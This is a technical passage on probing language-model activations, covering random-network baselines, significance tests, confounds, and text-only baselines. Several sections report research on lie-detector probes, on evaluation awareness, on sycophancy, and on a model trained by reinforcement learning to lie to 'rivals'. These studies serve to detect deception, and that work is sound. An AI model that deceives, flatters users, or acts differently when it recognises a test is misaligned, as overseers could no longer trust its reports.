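Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, compared trained and untrained sentence encoders on ten tasks. All the encoders used trained fastText word vectors, so in the untrained ones only the network that combined the vectors was random. The figures below give accuracy in percent on five of the tasks for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions.

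| Task | Average of the word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Detecting a replaced noun or verb | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

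Training added ten points on sentence structure and almost nothing on tense. Tense is easy to read from the word vectors because in 95% of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs. Training lowered the encoder's score on word content by 30 points. In the last row, averaged word vectors barely beat chance at detecting a replaced word, but the untrained encoder did as well as the trained one. Conneau and colleagues suspect that something in the architecture helps, but they could not say what.

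Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested a possible explanation for such scores. They trained probes for parts of speech on recurrent networks, first with all the labelled sentences and then with 1% of them. For the first recurrent layer, accuracy in percent was:

| | All labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 81.8 |
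| Untrained network | 93.7 | 74.5 |
| Trained language model | 96.7 | 94.8 |

The untrained network came within 3 points of the trained one and beat the lookup table when the probe had all the labels, but it was 20 points behind and worse than the lookup table with 1% of the labels. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of labels memorises which tag goes with which combination of neighbouring words. They trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its activation, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. The trained networks' advantage on parts of speech therefore can't come from better access to the neighbouring words.

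They also found that the first layer of the untrained network gave better part-of-speech accuracy than the second, 93.7 against 90.5. Earlier work had reported the same pattern in trained translation models. A difference between layers may come from the architecture, so claims about where a network stores a property need a random network for comparison just as much as claims that it stores the property at all.

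Later studies refined the baseline. *No Training Required* (2019) recommended comparing every sentence encoder with a random one of the same dimension, because larger encoders usually score higher even without training. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) kept ELMo's trained word layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. Voita and Titov compared the same partly random ELMo with the trained model and found a large difference in description length. *Neural Language Priors* (2019) drew several random encoders for each architecture and combined their results, so the baseline depends less on any single draw.

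### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. A researcher chooses a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then draws $B$ random networks, repeats the whole analysis on each, including training a new probe, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks with a score of at least } T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

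where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score. The method works for anything that produces a score, including sparse autoencoders.

The formula comes from assuming that training made no difference, so that the trained network is effectively one more random draw. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so it ranks first with probability $1/(B+1)$. Without the added 1, the formula would give $p = 0$ whenever the trained network ranked first, which is far more certainty than a few draws can support.

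With $B = 20$, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048, so $p$ falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network beats all twenty random ones. If one ties or beats it, $p$ rises to $2/21$, about 0.095. With $B = 100$, the smallest value is $1/101$, about 0.0099. Up to four random networks can then tie or beat the trained one with $p$ still below 0.05, since $5/101$ is about 0.0495, but a fifth raises it to 0.059. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below the threshold for any $B$. More draws allow smaller values of $p$, which a researcher needs when correcting for many layers or features.

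A small $p$ does not show how large the improvement is. The paper also reports an effect size, the distance between the trained network's score and the average random score in standard deviations of the random scores. The effect size can be large even when the improvement is small, if the random networks all score nearly the same. The test uses one set of sentences and one trained network, so it can't show that the result would hold for other sentences or a second training run.

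### Sentiment, parts of speech and place names

The paper applies the test in three experiments. Each uses 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation, in which every example serves once as test data.

In the first, the test with 1,000 film-review sentences, linear probes read sentiment from BERT's averaged activations, and no trained layer did significantly better than the same layer in the fully reinitialised networks. The significance threshold was 0.05, so at each layer at least five of the hundred random networks matched the trained one. But the effect size rose towards the later layers, so training may have brought an improvement too small for this experiment to detect.

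For parts of speech, the researchers trained one probe per layer on the activations of individual tokens in 500 sentences of news text. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. Even there, the effect was much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag. A probe on a random network can still learn each word's usual tag, as the lookup table did in the control-task example. The trained network's middle layers add something more, perhaps information about how the surrounding words change a word's role.

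The third experiment tests whether a language model represents geography. The researchers took Pythia-160m, a small language model, averaged its activations over the tokens of each place name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these averages. They scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that its predictions explain. This time they randomised only the transformer blocks (the attention and MLP layers) and kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's input.

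The embeddings gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45 before any block had processed the name. Pieces of place names are probably informative about location, since "-ville" and "San" are more common in some parts of the world than others. The random blocks lowered $R^2$ to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. The comparison with random blocks alone does not establish this. Random blocks make the coordinates harder to read, so trained blocks could score higher just by obscuring them less. For example, a final layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 would score above the random blocks (0.38) but below the embeddings (0.45). To show that the trained blocks add spatial information in a readable form, their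 score has to exceed 0.45.

### What each null model tests

A fully reinitialised network and one with trained embeddings are null models for different questions. The paper lists several other null models but does not run them.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher score for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialisation | The architecture and the input | Training made the property easier to read |
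| Random blocks, trained embeddings | The learned vector for each token as well | Training the blocks made it easier to read |
| One reinitialised block | All the other trained weights | The score depends on what that block learned |
| Early checkpoint | Everything learned up to that step | Later training made it easier to read |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The activations are related to the real labels |

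Reinitialising one block gives the later blocks activations unlike any they received in training, so a drop in the score may reflect general disruption rather than the loss of anything specific to the reinitialised block.

An early checkpoint is a copy of the network saved early in training, and it may already have learned the property. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the Pythia models at 32 points in training. They found that within about the first 1% of training, linear probes could already read information that the models' outputs did not yet show. If a probe does no better on the fully trained network than on an early checkpoint, the network may have learned the property very early.

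Different controls can also lead to different conclusions about the same probe. He and colleagues trained probes with shuffled labels on tasks such as identifying the greater of two numbers in a prompt. These probes scored below 0.56, close to the chance level of 0.5, so a high score with the real labels would pass this control. A probe might also score well on the network before any training, so they use an untrained checkpoint as a separate control.

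An untrained network could do well on number comparison because its activations may only need to identify which number came first and which came second. A linear probe can then learn a weight for each number in each position and add the two weights. If the weights increase with the second number and decrease with the first, the sum can be positive exactly when the second is greater. The probe learns the order of the numbers from its labels, so the network doesn't need to represent it. Shuffling the labels removes that order, so a shuffled-label control can't reveal that the network didn't need to represent it.

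A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, used linear probes to read chemical properties such as size, polarity and drug-likeness from the activations of SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step. The probes did essentially as well on every property with a random network of the same architecture. SynFlowNet's training had rewarded it for molecules that resemble drugs, yet the two networks' scores for drug-likeness were within 0.005 of each other. A S and colleagues attribute the probes' success to the architecture and to the description of each atom that the network receives as input. A comparison with a single random network can never give a $p$ below 0.5, but no significance test is needed when the trained network has no clear lead.

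### Why rotation does not test a linear probe

The paper also suggests rotating the activations as a cheap null, since it requires no new network. The researcher multiplies every activation by the same random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves all lengths and angles. For a linear probe, this changes nothing. Because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix,

$$(Qa) \cdot (Qh) = a^\top Q^\top Q h = a \cdot h.$$

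For every probe on the original activations, there is a probe on the rotated ones that gives the same prediction for every sentence. A probe with no penalty on its weights therefore reaches the same best fit and accuracy on both. All $B$ rotated copies tie with the original, so $p = (1+B)/(B+1) = 1$ however well the probe works. Penalising the sum of the squared weights does not change this, because $Qa$ has the same length as $a$. Penalising the weights' absolute values can break the tie, since it favours directions that use few units.

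Rotation is a useful null for claims about individual units. Suppose an activation has two units, and the first tracks sentiment perfectly while the second varies for unrelated reasons. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit mixes the two equally, and neither tracks sentiment well. A linear probe can still recover the original signal by combining them. If a researcher claims that one unit is a "sentiment neuron", that unit should score higher than the best unit does after most random rotations. Otherwise the score doesn't distinguish the network's own units from arbitrary directions.

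### When the trained network does not beat the null

A trained network can contain information even when probes read it no better than they do from random networks. In the film-review experiment, probes read sentiment from trained BERT far better than chance, so the information is there. The random networks contain it too, so the experiment gives no evidence that training put it there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise warns against concluding that information about parts of speech is missing from the BERT layers that failed that test.

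A failure also doesn't prove that training had no effect. The experiment may have been too small, or the words alone may predict the label so well that training can add little. The amount of data for the probe matters too. Zhang and Bowman used the same networks throughout, but training those networks improved part-of-speech accuracy by 3 points when the probe had all the labels and by 20 points when it had 1% of them. Testing a probe with several amounts of data would show such a difference.

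A claim about what a network has learned should therefore rest on the gain over the null,

$$\text{gain} = T_{\text{trained}} - \overline{T}_{\text{null}},$$

where the last term is the average score of the random networks. A score of 90% is weak evidence of learning if random networks reach 89%, and a score of 45% can be strong evidence if they reach 26%.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found a gain of about that size. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia articles and tested whether the models represent who did what to whom. Each model had to mark the part of a sentence that answered a question such as "Who took a walk?" This takes more than knowing the words, since "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same ones. The researchers froze the transformer blocks and trained only the token embeddings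 and a linear output layer. For the null baseline, they did the same with blocks that had random weights.

The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer. The random blocks reached 24.2 in the smallest model and 26.1 in the largest, so size alone helped very little. The trained blocks reached 36.4 and 44.7, and their gain over the random blocks rose from 12.1 to 18.6 points. Some of that gain may come from the embeddings, because the null starts from an entirely random model and its embeddings appear to lack the pretraining that the pretrained model's embeddings had.

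Griffiths and Musolesi also divide the gain by how much a model improves over the null when all its weights are trained on the task. From the smallest model to the largest, the gain grew, but the improvement from training all the weights grew faster, so the ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.47. A reader who saw only the ratio could wrongly conclude that larger models learn less about semantic roles from ordinary text.

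## Is the probe reading its target or a familiar property that goes with it?

A probe can pass its control task and outscore every random-network baseline, yet detect a different property from the one it is named after. Suppose most of the texts labelled "deceptive" in a training set are gloomy. A "deception probe" trained on them might detect tone instead. Neither control would reveal this, because a trained language model may well represent tone, and a probe can detect it without memorising anything. Statisticians call tone a confound here because it varies with the target in the data and could explain the probe's score by itself.

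### An invented example: deception and tone

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a probe on 1,000 texts, half deceptive and half honest. Of the deceptive texts, 90% are negative in tone, and 90% of the honest ones are positive. The resulting probe reads tone perfectly and nothing else, so it labels every negative text deceptive. Its accuracy then depends on how the test set combines the two properties:

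| Test set | Deceptive, negative | Deceptive, positive | Honest, negative | Honest, positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Every combination equally common | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Link reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

A probe that read deception itself would score the same on all three sets.

Most real probes probably read some of both. Let $\alpha$ be a probe's accuracy on texts whose tone fits their label, $\beta$ its accuracy on texts whose tone points the wrong way, and $p$ the share of texts whose tone fits. Then

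$$\text{accuracy} = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta.$$

The pure tone reader has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. A probe with $\alpha = 0.98$ and $\beta = 0.60$ would score 94%, 79% and 64% on the three sets. By the same formula, when $p$ is 0.9, a probe that reads only tone can score anything up to 90%, but a score of 97% requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.7. A researcher who has labelled the tone of each text can measure $\beta$ directly by scoring the probe on the hundred texts whose tone is misleading.

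### Common confounds and how to label them

To run this check, the researcher needs a measurement of the rival property for every text.

| Rival property | How it can come to follow the label | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Deceptive texts come from complaints and honest ones from praise | A sentiment label, or the score of a classifier trained on other texts |
| Topic | One class is older news and the other recent news | Subject, source and date |
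| Vocabulary | Toxic texts contain slurs | Word counts |
| Length | Test questions are longer than chat messages | Number of characters or tokens |
| Position | Activations from early in an answer succeed more often | The token's place in the text |
| Prompt format | Test questions are multiple choice | A format label |

Many probe targets are hard to separate from the vocabulary that goes with them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* traced most of a toxicity probe's signal to two features in the network's first layer. One responds to derogatory words about people's intelligence or rationality, and the other to expletives and slurs. Such words are part of what makes a text toxic, but a probe that relies on them may miss a politely worded threat and flag a news report that quotes a slur. The same paper found that a feature behind its sentiment probe responds to superlatives even when they are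 part of a proper name.

### Crossing the target with its rival

In a crossed design, the researcher collects or writes texts for every combination of target and rival. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used this design for probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Earlier work had trained such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in layout.

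Devbunova used four groups of prompts. Two were the usual ones: questions from standard benchmarks, and first messages from real chats. For the third, another language model rewrote chat messages in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The fourth was a free-form stand-in for evaluation, consisting of opening lines from a research dataset of dialogues. Devbunova then trained one linear probe on the two usual groups and another on all four, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation":

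| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | Chat messages | Chats in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two usual groups | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

With each group weighted equally, the first probe's accuracy is about 51%, almost exactly the accuracy expected in the invented example from a probe that reads only the rival property. Rewriting the chats in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was reading layout rather than formality.

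Length can't explain this result. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chats 113, so Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of chats from each bin. The other model sometimes filled in an answer when rewriting. Before Devbunova removed those answers, the first probe labelled only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation", so the answers had hidden part of the effect of format.

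The second probe's success is harder to interpret because the probe may have learned to recognise where its prompts came from. All its "deployment" prompts came from one collection of chats and all its "evaluation" prompts from research datasets, and Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four groups. The probe labelled every opening line of dialogue "evaluation", though such a line may contain nothing that marks it as a test. Crossing the target with format rules out only format as an explanation.

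Matched pairs are a more efficient design. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task once as a request for help and once as a test, with the two versions matched in style, length and topic. Averaging the differences between paired activations tends to cancel whatever the two versions share. The wording that distinguishes them remains, so the resulting direction might still track words such as "benchmark".

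### Reversing the link in lie detectors

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built real versions of the invented example's last test set. They asked language models factual questions under ordinary instructions and again under instructions to play one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most existing lie detectors separated true answers from false ones well, but the instructions alone predicted the label perfectly, because every false answer followed a character's instructions and every true answer followed ordinary ones. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's instructions.

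They then built three datasets in which truth runs against a suspected confound. In one, the model has to answer a sum and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which violates the instruction, and a wrong answer appears in square ones. A probe that reads obedience instead of truth will rank these answers backwards. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for three earlier probes and a new one:

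| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe: such statements plus ordered wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

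The second probe was trained on matched data, and its score barely changed when the instructions were made the same. It still did worst when truth and obedience conflicted, because its training pairs had not separated the two. Of the nine earlier probes, including one that von Klinski and colleagues adapted to chat format, eight scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on this dataset. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on some of the other datasets.

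The model usually finds obedient answers the most likely, so likelihood could be the real confound. Likelihood probably doesn't explain the "Did you lie?" probe's results, because that probe scored 1.000 on one of the other datasets, in which the false answer was more likely.

The new probe's training data included questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, so the model sometimes had to disobey to answer truthfully. The probe's perfect score against obedience therefore shows only that the training worked as intended. Its score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. Von Klinski and colleagues expect to find more confounds. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three reversed datasets but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

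### When two labels coincide completely

At a 90% link, some training texts still show the difference between the target and the rival property, but at 100% none do. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the 100% case with a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The code letters for the two answers change on every trial, so the letter does not reveal the bit.

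On ally trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on these trials receive identical labels, so they are one probe with two names. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, and swapping the labels reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative case that AUROC counts. So for any probe trained only on ally trials,

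$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 \quad \text{on rival trials}.$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on rival trials when scored against the truth, and therefore 0.994 when scored against the prescribed answer. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was clearly still readable, though a researcher who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two labels.

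Ally-trained probes do not always track the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 as truth probes. Ordinary validation cannot show in advance whether a probe will track the truth or the prescribed answer. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe retrained for one version of the prompt with one trained on another version and left unchanged. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

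The main limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe could be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. However, the model in that test was instructed, not trained, to lie to rivals, and it lied only part of the time.

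### Baselines that see only the text

A researcher can cross a target only with rival properties that someone has thought of. A text-only baseline tests for a broader range of confounds, because it can use any pattern in the words that predicts the label.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a clear method for building a baseline for probes that detect unsafe prompts. It counts the words in each prompt, gives more weight to words that occur in fewer prompts (TF-IDF weighting), and trains the same kind of classifier as the probe on these weighted counts, using the same training and test split. It repeats this with pairs of adjacent words and with sequences of three to five characters, and also tries the prompt's length alone. The baseline is whichever of the four performs best.

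*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline. Its baselines also use simple measurements, such as the number of capitalized words, the number of digits, and whether the question mentions a year. One baseline in *Represented but misread* (2026) is the average of the text's input embeddings, which come from the network but have not passed through any of its layers.

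The gap between probe and baseline varies greatly with the target. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.904 for toxicity. For sentiment it reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a probe transferred from another language model. The paper attributes the sentiment gap to word combinations such as "not bad", which word counts largely miss. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, a word-count baseline on the responses scored 0.84 to 0.97. The probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher on Llama.

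In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested their probes on requests with misleading wording. The probes read three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information (source), whether it needs calculation or other processing (transformation), and whether it changes something, as a booking does (world effect). To keep topic from predicting the label, they wrote much of the training data in sets of eight requests about the same scenario, with one request for each combination of the three properties.

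They then collected 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests checking live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. Choo and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 8B probes with a bag of words (counts of words and word pairs), an n-gram classifier that adds short character sequences, and E5, a neural network that turns a sentence into one vector. Accuracy is in percent:

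| Property (requests) | Bag of words | n-grams | E5 | Probe | Gain over bag of words | Gain over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (77) | 61.04 | 64.94 | 55.84 | 72.73 | 11.69 | 7.79 |
| Transformation (70) | 44.29 | 44.29 | 55.71 | 67.14 | 22.86 | 11.43 |
| World effect (73) | 79.45 | 76.71 | 75.34 | 97.26 | 17.81 | 17.81 |

The probes beat every baseline on every property, so they use information that these baselines miss. But the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Against the best one, the gain is half as large for transformation, and for source it is six requests out of 77, which could be chance. The misleading words also seem to affect the probes, since their accuracy on transformation was higher on ordinary requests, at 97.28%. On all three properties at once, probes on four models scored 58 to 62%, while no baseline exceeded 39%.

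### How a larger baseline can make a probe look better

Contamination probes need the strictest text baseline. Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions, which the model may have memorised. The probe is meant to separate suspect questions from ones the model has not seen, but any difference in wording between the two sets also separates them.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, starts from the requirement that such a probe beat the strongest classifier anyone can build from surface differences. Braun's control classifier receives the average input embedding, character sequences, simple counts and ratios, and statistics on how predictable each text is to an independent language model. The excess at layer $\ell$ is

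$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\text{control}},$$

where BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two sets.

This excess turned out to be a poor test. In simulations without any contamination, a test based on the largest excess across layers gave a false positive 3% of the time with 96 control features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The control classifier had only a few hundred texts to learn from, so the extra features lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.652 to 0.570 and made the probe look better by comparison.

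Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, using weights $w_\ell$ that sum to zero. The control's accuracy then cancels:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\left(\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\text{control}}\right) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\mathrm{BA}_\ell.$$

Accuracy can also change across layers because of wording alone. To correct for this, Braun splits the unseen texts into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the real sets do, trains probes to separate them, and subtracts their result.

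On WikiMIA, a popular dataset that divides Wikipedia texts by date, the control classifier scored about 0.856 without using the model under test. Texts from different dates also differ in topic and vocabulary, so a high probe score there is not evidence of memorisation, and Braun's method gives no verdict. On two parts of the Pile, a training corpus with a held-out portion, the control classifier was near chance and the method found no contamination. It also found none in a model whose developers had deliberately put test questions in its training data. One comparison gave p = 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty of the correction. The method may therefore be too insensitive to detect real contamination.

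The simulations suggest that researchers should avoid combining every available text feature in one large baseline. They can instead train several baselines separately and use the best, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* does. The baseline also needs enough labels. The toxicity classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. Researchers should choose the probe's layer on separate data, because picking the best of thirty layers on the test set gives the probe an unfair advantage.

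### When a text-only baseline is unfair

As Pimentel and colleagues argued, activations contain no information about a label that the complete input lacks. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* therefore can't be literally right when it concludes that Llama's activations contain some structure that cannot be recovered from the text. The probe's lead over the word-count baseline shows that something is easier to read from the activations than from word counts. Some of that lead may come from the user's question, which affects the activations but was not in the baseline's input.

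Beating a baseline means outperforming one particular method of predicting the label from the text, and researchers can make that method as strong as they like. They could use a large language model, which can identify sentiment, sarcasm, topic and much else. If the large model detects sarcasm as well as a probe on a small network does, this shows that sarcasm can be detected from the text, but the small network may still have a sarcasm feature. Requiring the probe to beat the large model would rule out nearly every feature that describes the text.

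For such features, weak baselines are more informative than strong ones. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses simple word-based classifiers because a high score is not evidence of sophisticated inference if a simple model also scores nearly perfectly. To find out what a network has learned, researchers should compare it with its own input embeddings or with random networks, not with a more capable model.

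A strong model that reads only the text is a fair baseline when the claim is about the network and not about the text. Braun's control includes another language model because whether a model has seen a question before depends on its training. Lying is similar, because the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. If a text-only classifier predicts the "lie" labels as well as the probe does, the dataset can't show that the probe reads the model's beliefs. The network may still represent those beliefs, but showing that would take different data.

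### Comparing the target's direction with its rival's

The researcher can also train a second probe for the rival property on the same layer and compare the two probes' directions. The second probe should learn from texts in which the target does not vary with the rival property. If the tone probe in the invented example learned from the same 1,000 texts as the deception probe, it could pick up deception as well.

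The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) compares emotion vectors with sentiment in two small Qwen models. Each of its eight emotion vectors is the average activation for texts with one emotion minus the average for the other seven. Its valence direction, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, is the average vector for joy, love, excitement and gratitude minus the average vector for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. A separate sentiment direction comes from positive and negative film reviews or tweets.

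They also measured coverage, the share of the sentiment direction $d$ that lies in the space spanned by all the emotion vectors:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\lVert Q Q^\top d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2},$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the emotion space. Random spaces of the same dimension provide the null.

| | Raw vectors | After removing the main pattern of neutral text |
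|---|---|---|
| Cosine of valence and sentiment | 0.041 to 0.232 | 0.551 to 0.717 |
| Coverage of sentiment by emotions | 40.9 to 59.4% | 40.5 to 66.9% |
| Coverage by random spaces | 0.4 to 1.1% | |

The coverage shows that emotion and sentiment overlap heavily, although the raw cosines suggest they are almost unrelated. The cosines are probably low because a single direction accounts for more than 99% of the variation among neutral texts. Activations vary so much along this direction that it can dominate a difference between two averages. When Khan and colleagues removed it, the cosine rose sharply.

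A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two features are distinct. Choo and colleagues found cosines between −0.030 and 0.016 for their three probes and note that this does not prove the properties independent. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. A high cosine can mislead too. In four of Jayabahu's models trained by reinforcement learning, the ally-trained probe and the one trained on both kinds of trial had cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer, though in most such models the two ranked rival trials in nearly opposite orders. Researchers should also compare the scores that two probes give to the same texts. For directions $a$ and $b$, the correlation between the scores is

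$$r = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{(a^\top \Sigma\, a)(b^\top \Sigma\, b)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Perpendicular directions can have strongly correlated scores if activations tend to vary along both at once.

The emotion vectors overlap with sentiment, but they seem to carry more than valence. In a test with seven of the emotions, leaving out love, the cleaned vectors separated each emotion from the other six with an average AUROC of 0.876 in the smaller model and 0.896 in the larger. A probe that read valence perfectly and nothing else would give all pleasant emotions one score and all unpleasant ones another. If the seven emotions were equally common, its AUROC would be 0.83 for each of the three pleasant emotions and 0.75 for each of the four unpleasant ones, or 0.79 on average. The cleaned vectors beat that average by only about 0.1, compared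 with nearly 0.4 over chance (0.5). Their lead may also be somewhat inflated, because Khan and colleagues used the same data to choose the layer.

### What the target adds to the controls

A residual test asks whether the target's score helps when the controls are already in the model. The researcher fits two classifiers on training texts. One predicts the label $y$ from the control scores $c$ alone, and the other also receives the probe's score $s$:

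$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = b + w \cdot c + \gamma s.$$

The result is the improvement on held-out texts when $s$ is included.

This test works only if the control scores are accurate. Suppose the researcher in the invented example measures tone with a classifier that is right 85% of the time. Predicting deception from that measurement is $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 78\%$ accurate. A probe that reads only tone reaches 90%, and the 12-point gap makes it wrongly appear to detect something about deception beyond tone. A tone probe trained on the same activations would be a stronger control.

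Khan and colleagues ran a residual test with sentiment as the label. Their control was the model's log-probability of answering "positive" minus that of answering "negative". Adding the eight emotion scores raised accuracy on tweets from 85.88% to 92.14% in the smaller model and from 92.48% to 94.03% in the larger one. Adding scores from random directions raised it only to 86.93% and 92.50%. But when they applied four such classifiers, trained on tweets or film reviews, to 20,000 Amazon reviews, the emotion scores changed accuracy by +1.58, +0.52, +0.04 and −0.30 points. Much of the improvement on tweets may therefore be specific to tweets.

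### Removing the rival from the activations

A more drastic method deletes the rival's direction from every activation and trains the target probe again. If $\hat{c}$ is the rival's direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (\hat{c} \cdot h)\,\hat{c}.$$

A probe that still works after the rival's direction is removed may still depend on the rival, because other directions may carry the same information. When Jayabahu removed the direction that distinguishes the two possible answers in a model's output and retrained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.997. Researchers can repeat the procedure, training a new rival probe each time and removing its direction, until no linear probe can detect the rival.

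Even then, the rival can survive in a nonlinear form. Suppose two units $u$ and $v$ each take the values 1 and −1 equally often within each tone, and are equal in every negative text and opposite in every positive one. Each unit averages zero for both tones, so a method that removes linear information has nothing to remove. Along any direction, the scores for each tone are symmetric around zero, so every linear probe on the two units has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But the product $uv$ is 1 for every negative text and −1 for every positive one, so a probe with a hidden layer can read tone perfectly. If the target probe has a hidden layer, the rival probe used for this check needs one too.

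Removal can also delete too much. Valence is part of emotion, and joy differs from anger partly because joy is pleasant. If the direction from anger to joy has a cosine of 0.8 with valence, deleting valence leaves only $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of its squared length. A joy probe would get worse even if it had been reading joy correctly, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been reading sentiment. To avoid this problem, the researcher can leave the activations unchanged and hold valence fixed, testing whether the probes can distinguish anger from fear, which are both unpleasant, or joy from gratitude, which are both pleasant.

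## How are discovered clusters compared with syntax and sentiment?

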